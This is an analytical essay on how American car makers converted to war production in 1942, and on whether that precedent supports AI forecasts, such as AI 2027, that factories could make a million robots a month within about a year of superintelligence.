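# The 1942 conversion of American car plants to war production as a precedent for making robots

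## The 1942 conversion and why robot forecasts cite it

In February 1942, two months after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, American car makers stopped building cars for civilians. For the rest of the Second World War they made trucks, tanks, aircraft, engines, guns and ammunition, and they went back to cars in 1945. Historians call this change industrial conversion. Recent forecasts about artificial intelligence cite it to estimate how long factories would need to start making robots in the millions, because whole industries have rarely changed their product at once.

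### From the first defence orders to the last car

*Arsenal in Transition* (Wanek, 2026), a study for an American defence think tank, reports that the American car industry made about 2.5 million cars in 1938, compared with 1.5 million in all other countries combined, and employed 516,000 people in 1940. The industry had almost no experience making weapons, and the Army had little to teach it about mass-producing them. Between 1920 and 1935 the Army built 35 tanks, using hand tools and a different design for each.

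Some preparation began well before the car lines stopped. In 1938 Congress authorised "educational orders", small contracts under which a manufacturer studied a weapon, proposed changes to make it easier to mass-produce and tested its manufacturing methods. Winchester, the gun maker, estimated that one such order let it start full-scale production of the M1 rifle a year earlier.

When Germany invaded France and the Low Countries in May 1940, President Franklin Roosevelt revived an advisory commission from the First World War and asked it to find a way to equip an army of two million men and build 25,000 aircraft. William Knudsen, the president of General Motors, joined for a salary of one dollar and turned to the companies he knew. According to *How Detroit Factories Retooled During WWII to Defeat Hitler* (Baime, 2020), Knudsen telephoned K. T. Keller, the head of Chrysler, to ask whether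 Chrysler could build tanks. Keller said he didn't know because he had never seen one. Chrysler broke ground for a tank plant soon afterwards.

Through 1941 the companies made both cars and war goods. They built about 3.6 million cars that year, and according to a 2012 Defense Media Network article on the ban, executives were reluctant to convert more plants while the car boom lasted. The Office of Production Management (OPM), the federal agency that took over from the advisory commission in January 1941, first negotiated a cut in civilian output and then imposed one. Wanek puts the mandatory cut at 43% for the year from August 1941.

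Pearl Harbor ended that compromise. *The Auto Industry Goes to War* recounts that OPM froze sales of new cars on 1 January 1942. On 16 January Roosevelt replaced OPM with the War Production Board (WPB), which had much wider powers. At its first meeting, the board ordered the companies to stop building passenger cars once they had filled their January quotas.

Sources disagree about when the ban took effect and when the last cars were built. Ashburton Guardian's *War Industries* (1942), a cable from Washington dated 20 January, reports that Donald Nelson, the WPB's chairman, ordered production to stop on 1 February. Seton Hall University's *Government Bans U.S. Auto Production* (1942) gives 2 February, which officials chose in place of 15 January after more than 400 dealers met a House committee. Companies then finished the cars already on their lines. This Day in Automotive History, a popular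 almanac, says the last Chryslers, Plymouths and Studebakers left their plants on 31 January and the last Ford on 2 February. The Ford date is probably wrong, because The Henry Ford's *Workers Celebrate Last Ford V-8 Car Made for the Duration*, the museum's record of a photograph donated by the company, shows the last V-8 coming off the line on 10 February. *American Automotive Industry During World War Two*, a hobbyist's page, gives the same day for the last Pontiac.

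*The Auto Industry Goes to War* and *Rationing on the Homefront* both give 22 February as the official end of civilian output. That date may instead refer to the government's stockpile of unsold cars, since the almanac gives it for a count of about 520,000 vehicles held back for doctors, police officers and other "essential drivers". The evidence best supports an end to civilian output in the first ten days of February, with Ford stopping on 10 February.

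The conversion was slower than popular accounts suggest. In the Detroit area alone, companies were to lay off 250,000 workers while they retooled their lines, and Defense Media Network cites a *New York Times* report from the time that war work was expected to take months to make up for the layoffs. Wanek puts the growth in the industry's defence work at 46% over the first two months, and he cites an estimate that 95.1% of the industry was on defence production by July 1942. That second figure is a share of whatever the industry was then doing, with car output at zero, so it could be near 100% while plants produced far less than the government wanted. It doesn't show that the conversion was complete in five months. Wanek describes the growth of national war production in the first half of 1942 as modest, with rapid expansion by the end of the year, and says it took until 1944 for industry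 to largely overcome its conversion problems.

In mid-1942 the Automotive Council for War Production, the industry's own coordinating body, reported on its first six months at war. According to Time's summary, the companies held $14 billion of war orders, were working three shifts a day, and had promised to build 75% of the country's aircraft engines and 40% of its tanks. Most of the deliveries had yet to be made.

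The WPB let several companies begin preliminary work on post-war models in the autumn of 1944. Civilian production resumed in the second half of 1945, and *The Auto Industry Goes to War* dates the restart to October. Production did not return to its 1941 level until 1949. Strikes and steel shortages contributed to the delay, but these companies still took about four years to get back to full output of a product they already knew how to make.

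### What the industry made

In *Arsenal of Democracy*, a history of the industry's war work, Hyde credits the car makers with one-fifth of the dollar value of all American war production. General Motors alone accounted for more than $12 billion, by Baime's figures, and became the largest military contractor in the world. The table combines company totals with shares of national output, most of which come from a page on the wartime economy at San Jose State University. A dash means no good figure is available.

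| Product | Output by car companies | Share of US output | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks | 2.6 million | practically all | San Jose State University; Time |
| Jeeps | about 659,000 (Willys-Overland and Ford) | – | Baime |
| Tanks | 47,203 | 53% | Wanek |
| Aircraft engines | 206,000 at General Motors alone | 75% | Baime; San Jose State University |
| Warplanes | 8,685 bombers at Ford; 13,000 Navy aircraft at General Motors | 10% | Baime; San Jose State University |
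| Machine guns | 1.9 million at General Motors alone, including submachine guns | 47% | Baime; San Jose State University |
| Aircraft bombs | – | 87% | San Jose State University |
| Artillery shells | 119.6 million at General Motors alone | – | Baime |

Production counts differ between sources, but not enough to change the overall picture much. The National WWII Museum's *Becoming the Arsenal of Democracy* puts the whole country's truck output at 2.4 million, less than the 2.6 million credited here to the car industry alone. The two figures must cover different periods or define trucks differently. For tanks, San Jose State University credits the industry with 49,000, slightly more than Wanek does.

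The car companies' share of war production varied widely by product. They made practically all the trucks and three-quarters of the aircraft engines, but only a tenth of the warplanes. Trucks and jeeps were similar to cars. Aircraft engines resembled car engines, which the companies already machined in large numbers, though less closely than it first appeared. Complete aircraft had very little in common with cars, and the established aircraft makers continued to build most of them.

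The totals also don't separate old car plants from factories that had never made a car. Wanek's 47,203 tanks came from "facilities operated by the automotive industry", which included both.

### Conversion, new building and tooling

Conversion means using an existing civilian plant's building, machines or workforce to make a different product. A new-build plant is put up on bare ground for the new product, even if a car company runs it. General Motors converted its Cadillac factory to build tanks. Chrysler's tank plant outside Detroit and Ford's Willow Run bomber plant are most often used to illustrate Detroit's conversion, but both were new-build.

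New building made up a large part of the whole. Wanek reports that in October 1941 the car companies had 62% of their defence work scheduled for new government-funded plants and 38% for converted ones. He argues for a modern conversion programme, so he has no obvious reason to play the converted share down. But in October 1941 the old plants were still busy, because the companies were selling every car they could make. After the ban the balance shifted towards conversion, and officials knew it. One of the opening talks in the War Production Board's *Converting Industry* (1942), the transcript of a conference held on 13 February 1942, is about moving from expansion to conversion. Even then, officials didn't expect old plants to do the whole job. The U.S. government's *Conversion*, a wartime pamphlet urging industry on, estimated that the men and machines behind $20 billion of the previous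 year's goods could be converted, and that these, together with special-purpose plants "built and building", would bring output close to the 1942 goal of $40 billion. These figures cover all American industry, and the capacity to make a dollar's worth of refrigerators doesn't convert neatly into the capacity to make a dollar's worth of shells, but they give a sense of the proportions officials had in mind.

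The use of converted plants also varied by product. In Wanek's account, trucks, jeeps and small miscellaneous goods came mostly from converted plants, while tanks and aircraft needed both government-funded construction and existing civilian capacity.

Much of the reason is tooling, the dies, jigs, fixtures and specially set machines that a plant needs for one particular product. A car plant's press drives a heavy ram downwards and can form many different parts, depending on the dies fitted inside it. The dies are matched blocks of hard steel, cut to the form of a single part. A set of dies for a Ford fender makes only that fender, and a deep or complicated panel may need several sets, because the sheet takes its final shape over a series of strokes. To press a different part, engineers must design new dies, and toolmakers must cut them, try them out and correct them until the parts fit.

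A car press line could not stamp wing parts until somebody made the dies, and no press could produce a bomber's wing whole. The wing consists of long spars and many ribs with a thin aluminium-alloy skin riveted over them. A press can form the ribs and brackets, but thousands of light pieces must then be held in exact position while workers drill and rivet them. That requires jigs (frames that locate the parts and guide the tools) on the scale of the wing itself. Car plants, which joined steel panels largely by welding, had no such jigs. Their experience with steel dies was also only a partial guide, because aluminium alloy springs back further than body steel when the press releases it.

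According to Wanek, Ford had to design 8,128 new machine tools to produce aircraft engines, even though the car companies already made engines by the million. A machine tool is a powered machine, such as a lathe or a milling machine, that cuts or shapes metal. Car makers had set up many of theirs to perform a single operation on a single part very fast, which made cars cheap but the machines hard to reuse.

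*The Auto Industry Goes to War* describes the conversion of car plants in 1942. Workers broke large machines out of their foundations with jackhammers, tore out and rebuilt conveyors, and sent half-finished car parts to steel mills for remelting. Many of the dies were scrapped. The article describes plants upended "almost overnight", which may well be true of the clearing-out, but refilling the space with working tools was slower. Companies still kept their buildings and power supply, their more adaptable machines, a trained workforce, and engineers who knew how to break a complicated job into short, repeatable steps.

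Designing the product to suit existing tools also avoided some of the retooling. Chrysler powered some of its Sherman tanks by joining five of its six-cylinder car engines into one 30-cylinder unit of 425 horsepower. The engine was ungainly, but Chrysler already knew how to make the parts. This supports forecasts of a fast changeover to robots, because a good enough designer might use the same approach more often and more cleverly.

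Tooling also explains why it matters which moment counts as the end of a conversion. A plant can produce its first unit with only part of its tooling in place, if skilled workers fit pieces by hand and other factories supply what is missing. Chrysler finished its first tank before its new plant had all its walls. Running at the planned rate is much harder, because every tool has to work, every supplier has to keep up and every station needs workers who know the job. The rise in output from the first unit to the planned rate is called the ramp. Suppose a plant plans to build 500 tanks a month, completes its first in month eight and reaches 500 a month in month twenty. Eight months and twenty months are both accurate lengths for the conversion, so someone impressed by its speed can cite the first and a sceptic the second.

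The start of the conversion is as hard to date as its end. Counting from February 1942 makes conversion look faster than it was at any plant that already had war orders. When the ban came, Alvan Macauley, the chairman of Packard and president of the manufacturers' association, spoke of firms that already had war assignments under way, "many of them at full speed", and of their experience in "the difficult tooling and make-ready periods". Defense Media Network thinks he was covering for an industry that had been slow to convert, which seems fair for the plants still making cars. At the others, the work that produced results in 1942 had begun in 1940 or 1941.

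### The precedent in robot forecasts

AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario of AI development published in 2025, is probably the best-known forecast to rely on this history. *How Quickly Could Robots Scale Up*, by Benjamin Todd, also points to the wartime car companies, and Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up* uses the mobilisation as a reference case. In AI 2027, superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, arrives in December 2027, and by the end of 2028 new and converted factories are producing a million robots a month. The scenario cites the wartime switch from cars to planes and tanks and depicts "something similar, except faster", because superintelligences would be managing the process. Planes and tanks are awkward examples because so much of that work went into newly built plants. But the comparison depends on how long individual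 plants took to reach their planned rate in the 1940s, and on whether the same factors would set the pace for robots.

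## The case that car plants could make robots at scale in about a year

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, makes the best-known version of this case. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, directs the group, and Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, helped to write the scenario. They defended its robot numbers in Dwarkesh Patel's *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, a podcast interview released with the scenario in April 2025. Their argument runs roughly like this:

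1. Superintelligence arrives in a world whose factories are much as they are today.
2. In the Second World War, Ford went from the government's first request to a bomber an hour in about three years.
3. Superintelligences could do a comparable job about three times faster.
4. Robots resemble cars closely enough for car plants to make them.
5. So about a year after the AIs want robots, factories could be producing a million a month.

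Only the three-year figure comes from history. The threefold speed-up is a guess, and the claim about robots and cars combines a fair observation about parts with an assumption about tooling.

### The scenario and its numbers

In the scenario AI 2027, the American and Chinese governments set up special economic zones in 2028 because each fears the other's new weapons. They waive red tape in these zones and let AI plan production. Investors put in trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs to AI move to the zones for high pay, and the AI instructs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses in every detail of building the factories. Most of the new capacity is used to build more capacity.

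The AIs convert existing plants first because they start with data centres but no plants of their own. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander expects them to begin in car factories, probably around Detroit, with human workers, and then move into the zones.

A million robots a month is 12 million a year. Epoch AI estimates that the world already makes about 33 million wheeled robots a year, mostly vacuum cleaners. But Alexander was talking about humanoids, which have roughly human bodies and could take over work designed for people. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, so the scenario needs about 750 times as many a year.

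Alexander told Patel that Tesla produces "like a quarter of that" in cars, meaning a quarter of a million a month, and Kokotajlo pointed out that this left only a fourfold increase in one company's output. The Tesla figure looks too high. It implies three million cars a year, four times the output of Tesla's largest factory, in Shanghai, which makes 750,000 a year according to a note in AI 2027. Kokotajlo is still right that one company is a small part of the industry. But matching a million a month would take about sixteen plants as productive as Shanghai, all converting at the same time. A whole industry did convert together in 1942, so this isn't absurd, though plants that convert together compete for the same toolmakers and suppliers.

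### Three years divided by three

Alexander told Patel that the wartime bomber plants were the fastest conversion in history that the group could find. He counted about three years from the decision until the plants were making a bomber an hour. He guessed that superintelligence might do it three times faster "if everything goes right", which gave him a year.

Alexander's example, Willow Run, was a new-build plant. In the interview he first describes car factories being turned over to bombers, and later a giant factory in the middle of nowhere, with workers' housing going up at the same time. This slip could strengthen or weaken his case. Converting an existing plant should be quicker, even without AI, if putting up the building took much of the three years, but an existing building saves much less time if most of it went on tooling.

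He gave Patel several reasons to expect the conversion to go faster this time. He said the wartime effort was "kind of a comedy of errors", and superintelligences would avoid its mistakes. They would be better than people at logistics and at getting through bureaucracy. An arms race with China would push the government to grant permissions. And an AI company could afford the factories, since OpenAI was already worth more than all the American car makers except Tesla combined.

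Two of these reasons don't support a speed-up. Astral Codex Ten points out that Ford had near-unlimited money and government support in the 1940s, along with talented managers and an existing capacity to build and staff factories. An arms race and a rich buyer would recreate those conditions, so they support a three-year conversion by the AIs but not a faster one. Buying the car makers would stop the plants making cars, as the War Production Board's order did in 1942, but it wouldn't by itself bring in their suppliers.

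The threefold gain therefore has to come from better planning. Kokotajlo asked Patel to imagine about a million superintelligences, each thinking 50 to 100 times faster than a person and learning more from every experiment than the best human. Alexander gave the example of SpaceX, where Elon Musk can push only so many engineers to work faster, while a superintelligence could assign a separate copy of itself to each of 10,000 parts.

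This argument is persuasive for delays caused by slow decisions, faulty drawings or late parts, but much less so for the hours a milling machine needs to cut a die. Suppose 12 of the 36 months went on work that no planner could shorten. Tripling the speed of the other 24 would give a total of 20 months, and even instant planning would leave a year. So the estimate depends heavily on how much of the wartime delay came from bad planning.

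Other forecasters have guessed at the same factor. AI 2027 uses about five, but describes the figure in a note as very uncertain. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough note for the research group Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) suggest two to four for the rate at which an automated economy could reproduce its own factories and machines. Only Alexander applied his factor to Willow Run, but the same calculation can be done with the others.

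| Source | Speed-up from AI | Three years becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander, to Patel | 3 times | 12 months |
| AI 2027 | about 5 times | about 7 months |
| *How Quickly Could Robots Scale Up* | 2 to 10 times | 18 to 4 months |
| Davidson and Hadshar | 2 to 4 times | 18 to 9 months |

Davidson and Hadshar at least start from data. Studies of manual work suggest that the best workers produce up to twice the average, and the best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Multiplying the two gives a factor of six, which they thought too aggressive because factories are hard to build quickly. But these studies compare firms that are already running, so they are weak evidence of how fast anyone can retool a plant.

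Alexander doesn't fully believe the one-year figure. He told Patel that he saw only about a 20% chance of events moving as fast as the scenario, and that the pace was Kokotajlo's estimate, not his own median. On his blog he calls himself "skeptical" of the step from three years to one, but admits he has only vague heuristics against it. Kokotajlo also said it might take several years, or less than one.

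### The same estimate from growth rates

Kokotajlo made the wartime comparison before AI 2027 came out, in a January 2025 comment on *How Quickly Could Robots Scale Up*. He imagined a world without superintelligence in which everyone thought humanoid robots were the key to victory. He estimated that combat aircraft production had grown about tenfold in one to two years early in World War II and then roughly doubled each year. From this he inferred that humanoid output might grow about tenfold a year.

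Epoch AI projects that about 200,000 humanoids a year will be made by the end of 2027 if current trends continue with some slowing. Reaching the scenario's 12 million a year would take a sixtyfold increase, or about 21 months if output grows tenfold a year. Epoch AI's figures for wartime growth are lower. After the demand shock, American tank output grew about 4.5-fold a year and fighter output 2.8-fold. The sixtyfold increase would take roughly two years and nine months at the tank rate and four years at the fighter rate.

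Superintelligence would have to make the process between two and four times faster than the wartime economy to fit it into one year. That range is close to Alexander's estimate of three times, which makes his estimate look less arbitrary. It could still be wrong, because the speed-up is an assumption, and growth from a base of 200,000 only continues if every part of the supply chain grows too.

### Whether robots are enough like cars

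Kokotajlo has kept using the argument. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, summarises him as expecting a robot economy "in months". She says he expects car factories to be converted to make robots because cars and robots have similar components, and compares this to how wartime governments redirected civilian industry.

Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a humanoid robot, like a car, uses metal, motors, batteries, electronics and sensors, and should cost tens of thousands of dollars at car-industry volumes. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour does $720 of work a day and pays for itself in six weeks, so investors would have strong reason to bid for factories. But Binder, who assumes AI that matches human workers and no superintelligence, expects robot output to reach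 tens of millions "within a few years". A one-year estimate based on the likeness to cars therefore has to assume a further speed-up.

Floor space seems to be no obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that a humanoid factory could make about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, compared with about 0.1 vehicles for car factories. At those rates, a car plant could make nearly as many robots as cars. The robot figure is based on a discounted target, rather than measured output, for one American factory that currently makes a few hundred robots a year.

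Patel objected that a humanoid is much more sophisticated than a 1940s bomber. Alexander replied that the bomber factories were also much less sophisticated than a modern car factory. His point is partly fair, but whether a plant's tools suit the new product matters more than how sophisticated the plant is. Epoch AI estimates that fully retooling an American car assembly plant takes six to ten months, which fits within the forecast, but the plant it cites switched from one kind of car to another.

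The parts in short supply are also ones that robots don't share with cars. Epoch AI found that the world makes plenty of cameras, batteries and bearings. The shortage is in precision reducers, compact gearboxes that sit between a motor and a joint, lowering the motor's speed and increasing its turning force. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. If robot makers took the entire current supply, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year, one twenty-fourth of the number the AI 2027 scenario requires.

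Reducers might, like aircraft engines, need thousands of new machine tools, which even Ford needed to make the engines. The best reply on the forecasters' side is that superintelligences would design the robot as well as the factory. They could choose simpler hands or joints that existing machines can make, as Chrysler did with its tank engine. Epoch AI lends this reply some support by noting that better software has often made up for crude robot hardware.

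### From converted plants to a robot economy

Davidson and Hadshar describe conversion as part of a longer process they call an industrial explosion, a feedback loop in which robots build more robots. They divide the process into three stages.

- **AI-directed human labour.** Workers wear cameras and microphones, and AI advises each of them in real time. Davidson and Hadshar guess that physical output could rise about tenfold, from better workers, better-run firms and office staff who move into manual jobs.
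- **Fully autonomous robot factories.** Robots take over the physical work, including the work of making robots.
- **Nanotechnology.** Very small machines build things faster than large ones can.

Converting car plants would start in the period of AI-directed labour and continue as robots took over the work. Davidson and Hadshar don't cite the war, but they expect existing factories to switch to making robots before anyone needs to build many new ones.

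They estimate how long the robot population would take to double once robots do all the work. American manufacturing adds value each year equal to about half the value of its buildings and equipment, which suggests a doubling time of two years, and better management by AI might cut that to a year or less. They check this with a hypothetical $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year and so pays for itself in five months. Adding the cost of new factories lengthens this to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour shortens it to about one. Their confidence is limited, as the main text puts the doubling time at around a year while the appendix ends with "a few years".

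AI 2027 reaches a similar figure by comparing weights. A car plant produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, so a robot economy might copy itself in about that time. This is weak evidence, because a car plant assembles steel, glass and batteries made in other plants, and the comparison leaves out the weight of the machinery used to make them.

Even if robot production doubled every year, it wouldn't reach a million a month by the end of 2028, because that sixtyfold increase would take about six years. Davidson and Hadshar write that even after someone develops a perfect humanoid, it will take years to make millions. Nearly all of AI 2027's robots would therefore have to come from converting existing plants, which is why the wartime comparison matters so much to the forecast.

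### How the dates have moved

According to a note in AI 2027, the scenario follows roughly the most likely course of events, though its writers' median date for human-level AI was somewhat later. Kokotajlo has since moved his guess from 2027 to 2028. By 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he was arguing that superintelligence was "probably only a few years away". His group had also published AI 2040: Plan A, which proposes a verified deal between the United States and China to slow down.

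The one-year estimate starts when superintelligence arrives, so a later arrival doesn't lengthen it and might make it easier to meet. If production of humanoid robots kept doubling every six to nine months, which Epoch AI doubts, it would multiply by 2.5 to 4 in each year of delay. One year's delay would then cut the required increase from sixtyfold to between fifteenfold and twenty-fourfold.

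## The case that it would take several years or more

People who doubt the one-year estimate mostly agree that car plants could make robots, but they think it would take longer, with estimates from about three years to fifty. Dwarkesh Patel argued for a longer wait while interviewing Kokotajlo and Alexander. The fullest exchange on the subject is *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation between Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee in the magazine Asterisk. Cotra works at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Lee writes the newsletter Understanding AI and has reported on self-driving cars and delivery robots.

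Some of the spread arises because they are timing different events.

| Who | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, to Patel | A robot economy that could carry on without people | About a year after superintelligence |
| Patel | A robot economy that could carry on without people | Around 2040 |
| Cotra | AI that can maintain and expand itself without human labour | More likely than not within 10 years |
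| Lee | AI that can maintain and expand itself without human labour | Median 50 years; under 10% within 20 years |
| Lee | 100 million to a billion cheap, easily repaired robots | 10 to 20 years after a working prototype |
| Epoch AI | 5 to 10 million humanoids a year | Plausible three years after a surge in demand |

Kokotajlo asked Patel to suppose that an army of superintelligences existed in early 2028 and that the president was eager to deploy it, and then to estimate when the factories, vehicles and robots could keep going if all the humans dropped dead. Patel said he would need to sit down with the numbers, but guessed 2040. Kokotajlo replied, "Ten years, basically, instead of one year," and added that they agreed on the core model.

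That comparison overstates their disagreement about car plants. An economy that runs without people needs mines, chip factories and power stations as well as robots, so it should arrive some time after robot output reaches a million a month. Somebody could expect car plants to reach that rate in two years and still agree with Patel about 2040. Lee's ten to twenty years also includes the time to build up a fleet. Even at a million a month, building 100 million robots would take more than eight years.

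Epoch AI's estimate comes closest to covering the same period as the forecasters' estimates. It assumes ordinary human managers and a surge in demand at the end of 2027, after robots have become able to do most manual work. By the end of 2030, Epoch AI considers 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable, while more than 15 million would need things to go unusually well. The 12 million a year in AI 2027 falls just above its plausible range. Reaching that rate without help from superintelligence might therefore take a little over three years if things went well and a useful robot had already been developed. The much longer estimates depend on doubts about whether such a robot will have been developed, and about how quickly anyone can learn to make it.

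### Learning by making things

Patel compares humanoids with bombers, and Alexander replies that car plants have advanced too. This reply is partly persuasive, because engineers can reprogram a robot arm and fit a new gripper so that it welds a different part. But a highly automated line also has more equipment to reset and debug, so a modern plant might change over faster or slower than an old one.

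Patel has a better argument about where practical knowledge comes from. Engineers had working steam engines before they had a theory of thermodynamics, and deep learning depended on chips that the video-game industry had already paid for. He thinks much productivity growth comes from people such as a chip-plant worker who finds a better way to run a process. A superintelligence in a data centre would only have read about such work. He added that China's rapid growth, which Alexander had offered as an encouraging example, depended on copying existing Western technology.

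Alexander and Patel also disagreed about SpaceX. Alexander thought it had moved two to five times faster than NASA. Patel replied that it had still taken two decades of experiments, many of which failed in ways nobody would have expected. Alexander's ratio is probably fair, but NASA was slow, and wartime Ford would be harder to beat by the same factor.

Kokotajlo accepts that superintelligences would need hands-on experience. In his account they get it by directing existing companies and factories, and they learn more from each attempt than people would. Wright's law, which Alexander brought up in the interview, gives a way to estimate what that would be worth. Each time the total number of units made doubles, the labour or cost per unit falls by a roughly constant percentage. If the saving is 20%, then

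hours for the *n*th robot = hours for the first robot × *n*^(−0.32).

If a superintelligence learned ten times as much from each robot as people do, its thousandth robot would take as many hours to build as their ten-thousandth, or about half as many as their thousandth. This gain comes only once, and afterwards each doubling of the total number built would cut the hours by the same percentage as it does for people.

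The gain is still large when output is growing quickly. A manufacturer that needs only a tenth as many robots to learn the same lessons saves a year if output grows tenfold annually, and about a year and a half if it grows 4.5-fold annually, as wartime tank output did. That is a good part of the two years that Alexander needs to save. But the tenfold advantage in learning is an assumption, and it would shorten only the time it takes to increase production, not the months before the first robot, when toolmakers are still cutting dies.

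Alexander also expects superintelligences to rely more on simulation and less on physical testing. He imagined simulation growing from half of the work to 90%. Engineers already simulate the stresses in a metal part very well. Wear, friction and contact with soft objects are harder to simulate, and a robot's hands and joints depend on all of them.

### Hands, repairs and tacit knowledge

Lee became cautious about robots partly because one of his predictions was wrong. About six years before the conversation, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, wheeled boxes that brought people lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has since grown a lot, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects that reliability, repairs, human labour and thin margins held them back, and doesn't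 think they needed any major hardware breakthrough.

Thin margins may be less of a problem for a humanoid that replaces a worker, if Binder is right that it would pay for itself in six weeks. But that calculation assumes the robot keeps working, and Lee's main worry is that it won't. His example is a robot that goes back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. At Binder's $720 a day, it would have earned about $5,000 by then. The robot could still make money if it only needed a cheap replacement motor, but it would lose money if it needed a new arm every week.

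How long robots last also determines how many a given rate of production can keep at work. Making a million a month would eventually support a working population of 60 million if each robot lasted five years, but only about 230,000 if each lasted a week and nobody could repair it. Factories could therefore meet the production target in AI 2027 without coming close to the robot economy it describes.

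Lee and Cotra disagree most directly about the robots' bodies. Lee points to the human hand, which has many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it. He says that dancing, which looks harder, is easier for a robot. Cotra leans towards thinking that poor brains are the main reason today's humanoids aren't useful, as she thinks was the case with self-driving cars. Superintelligence would largely remove that problem.

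Lee conceded that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people had redesigned the world's machines to have bigger knobs. Better hands would also make mass production harder. Epoch AI reports that the current version of Tesla's Optimus has about 50 actuators, the powered units that move its joints, in each hand. If other companies followed, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. A robot for warehouses or light manufacturing may not need such hands, so a designer in a hurry would probably choose a simple gripper.

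Lee and Cotra also discussed tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people have but haven't written down. Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and the textbooks. He thought it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the chip factories, because thousands of specialists in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra replied that companies would already have trained AI on these jobs because automating them would be profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

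Clara Collier, who moderated, thought the financial incentive to automate chip factories was much stronger than the one to deploy sidewalk robots. Lee wondered whether replacing the staff would make a factory run faster or only save on wages. Cotra answered that the profit would come from building more factories, since AI companies already wanted more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could make. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but suspected that expertise was harder to supply.

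Lee's thought experiment applies less to a car plant, because the workers would still be there and the AI could direct them. Lee thinks an AI could run a society through people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything cheaply. The difficulty would shift to suppliers, because car workers know little about making precision reducers. But reducers are much less demanding to make than chips. Epoch AI notes that reducer makers work to tolerances of micrometres rather than nanometres and don't need clean rooms.

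### A design that already works

Consolidated Aircraft's B-24 bomber had been flying for about a year when Ford took it on, so Ford's job was to make an existing design in quantity. There is no obvious equivalent yet among general-purpose robots. According to Epoch AI, most current humanoids can't do much useful work, and people buy them mainly for research or marketing.

Toolmakers may have to start again if engineers change the shape of a robot's elbow housing after the dies are ready. They can begin before the whole design is finished, but they risk making expensive scrap. Counting three years from the government's request to Ford leaves out the time Consolidated's engineers spent designing and testing the B-24 bomber. A fair comparison with an unproven robot would have to include that time.

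AI 2027 assumes that superintelligence would supply the design. In its scenario, by September 2027 a company has 300,000 copies of an AI that is better at AI research than any human, each running at about 50 times human speed. Together they do as much thinking as 15 million researchers. Yet AI progress speeds up only about 50-fold, because the company lacks the computing power to run enough experiments. Robot designers would face a similar limit with prototypes and test rigs, which take longer to obtain than computer time.

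Some tests also take a fixed amount of time. Proving that a joint lasts 5,000 hours takes about seven months of continuous running. A shorter test of a thousand joints would catch early defects, but wouldn't show what happens after 4,000 hours. Engineers can overload a part to age it faster, if they have good reason to think it will fail the same way it would in normal use. Superintelligences might be much better at judging that. They could also decide to ship unproven robots and replace the failures.

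Kokotajlo told Patel that companies would download the AIs' designs, manufacture them and test them, and the one-year estimate has to cover that work. He also pointed out that several companies were already producing humanoids in 2025 and expected cheaper and better ones by 2027. If Cotra is right that brains are the main problem, this is a strong reply, because car plants could copy a body that other companies had been improving for years and the superintelligence would provide the missing software. If Lee is right about the bodies, the plants would have to wait for a new design or make something less capable.

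Wartime manufacturers sometimes tooled up for a product that was still changing. Wanek describes tanks as an emerging technology that the United States developed rapidly and first produced at scale during the war. So conversion doesn't strictly require a settled design, but it goes more slowly without one. Wanek lists costly, time-consuming design changes among the main obstacles to war production. These changes may be one of the sources of delay that superintelligence could reduce most. The Army and the companies had to negotiate changes with each other, while a single planner in charge of both the robot and the factory could make them in batches.

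### How people remember the war

Several defence analysts and historians think the mobilisation is a less encouraging precedent than its reputation suggests. Hacker (2025), in *Arsenal of Democracy: Myth or Model?*, published by the same think tank as Wanek's study, argues that pride and nostalgia have obscured how much the mobilisation cost and how long it took. Planners and industrial leaders expected it to take 18 months, but it took several years, with output peaking in 1943 and 1944. Most of the new munitions plants were running before the United States entered the war. The Hoover Institution's *The Arsenal of Democracy* dates the start of the mobilisation to 1934 and its acceleration to 1940. The 1934 date is of little use for the car industry, since Wanek finds no steps towards broader mobilisation until 1938, but even 1938 was several years before the last civilian car was built.

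Planners believed before the war that conversion would be easy. Between 1930 and 1939, the War Department drafted four mobilisation plans that relied on civilian industry for 90% of munitions. Wanek says that military staff with limited experience of industry wrote most of them, and that this led to the "false notion" that existing civilian capacity could easily be adapted. AI forecasters, who mostly have backgrounds in software or writing, could be making the same mistake.

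Mark Wilson argues in *Destructive Creation* (2016), which Wanek cites, that business leaders presented war production as a victory for private enterprise and played down how much of it the government had financed, owned and supervised. Hacker likewise reports that the government paid for nearly all the expansion in munitions production. A similar robot programme would need somebody to take the financial risk, as investors do in AI 2027.

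Hacker also thinks the United States was unusually well placed in the 1940s, with years to prepare, a mostly safe homeland, plentiful raw materials and the world's largest reserve of civilian factories. By many measures China is now the stronger manufacturer, and CSBA, Hacker's think tank, says elsewhere that the old conditions are "long gone". This is a stronger argument against rapid conversion in Detroit than against rapid robot production anywhere in the world. Epoch AI estimates that a new factory takes as little as six to nine months to build in China, compared with two years or more in most Western countries, and in AI 2027 both countries are building.

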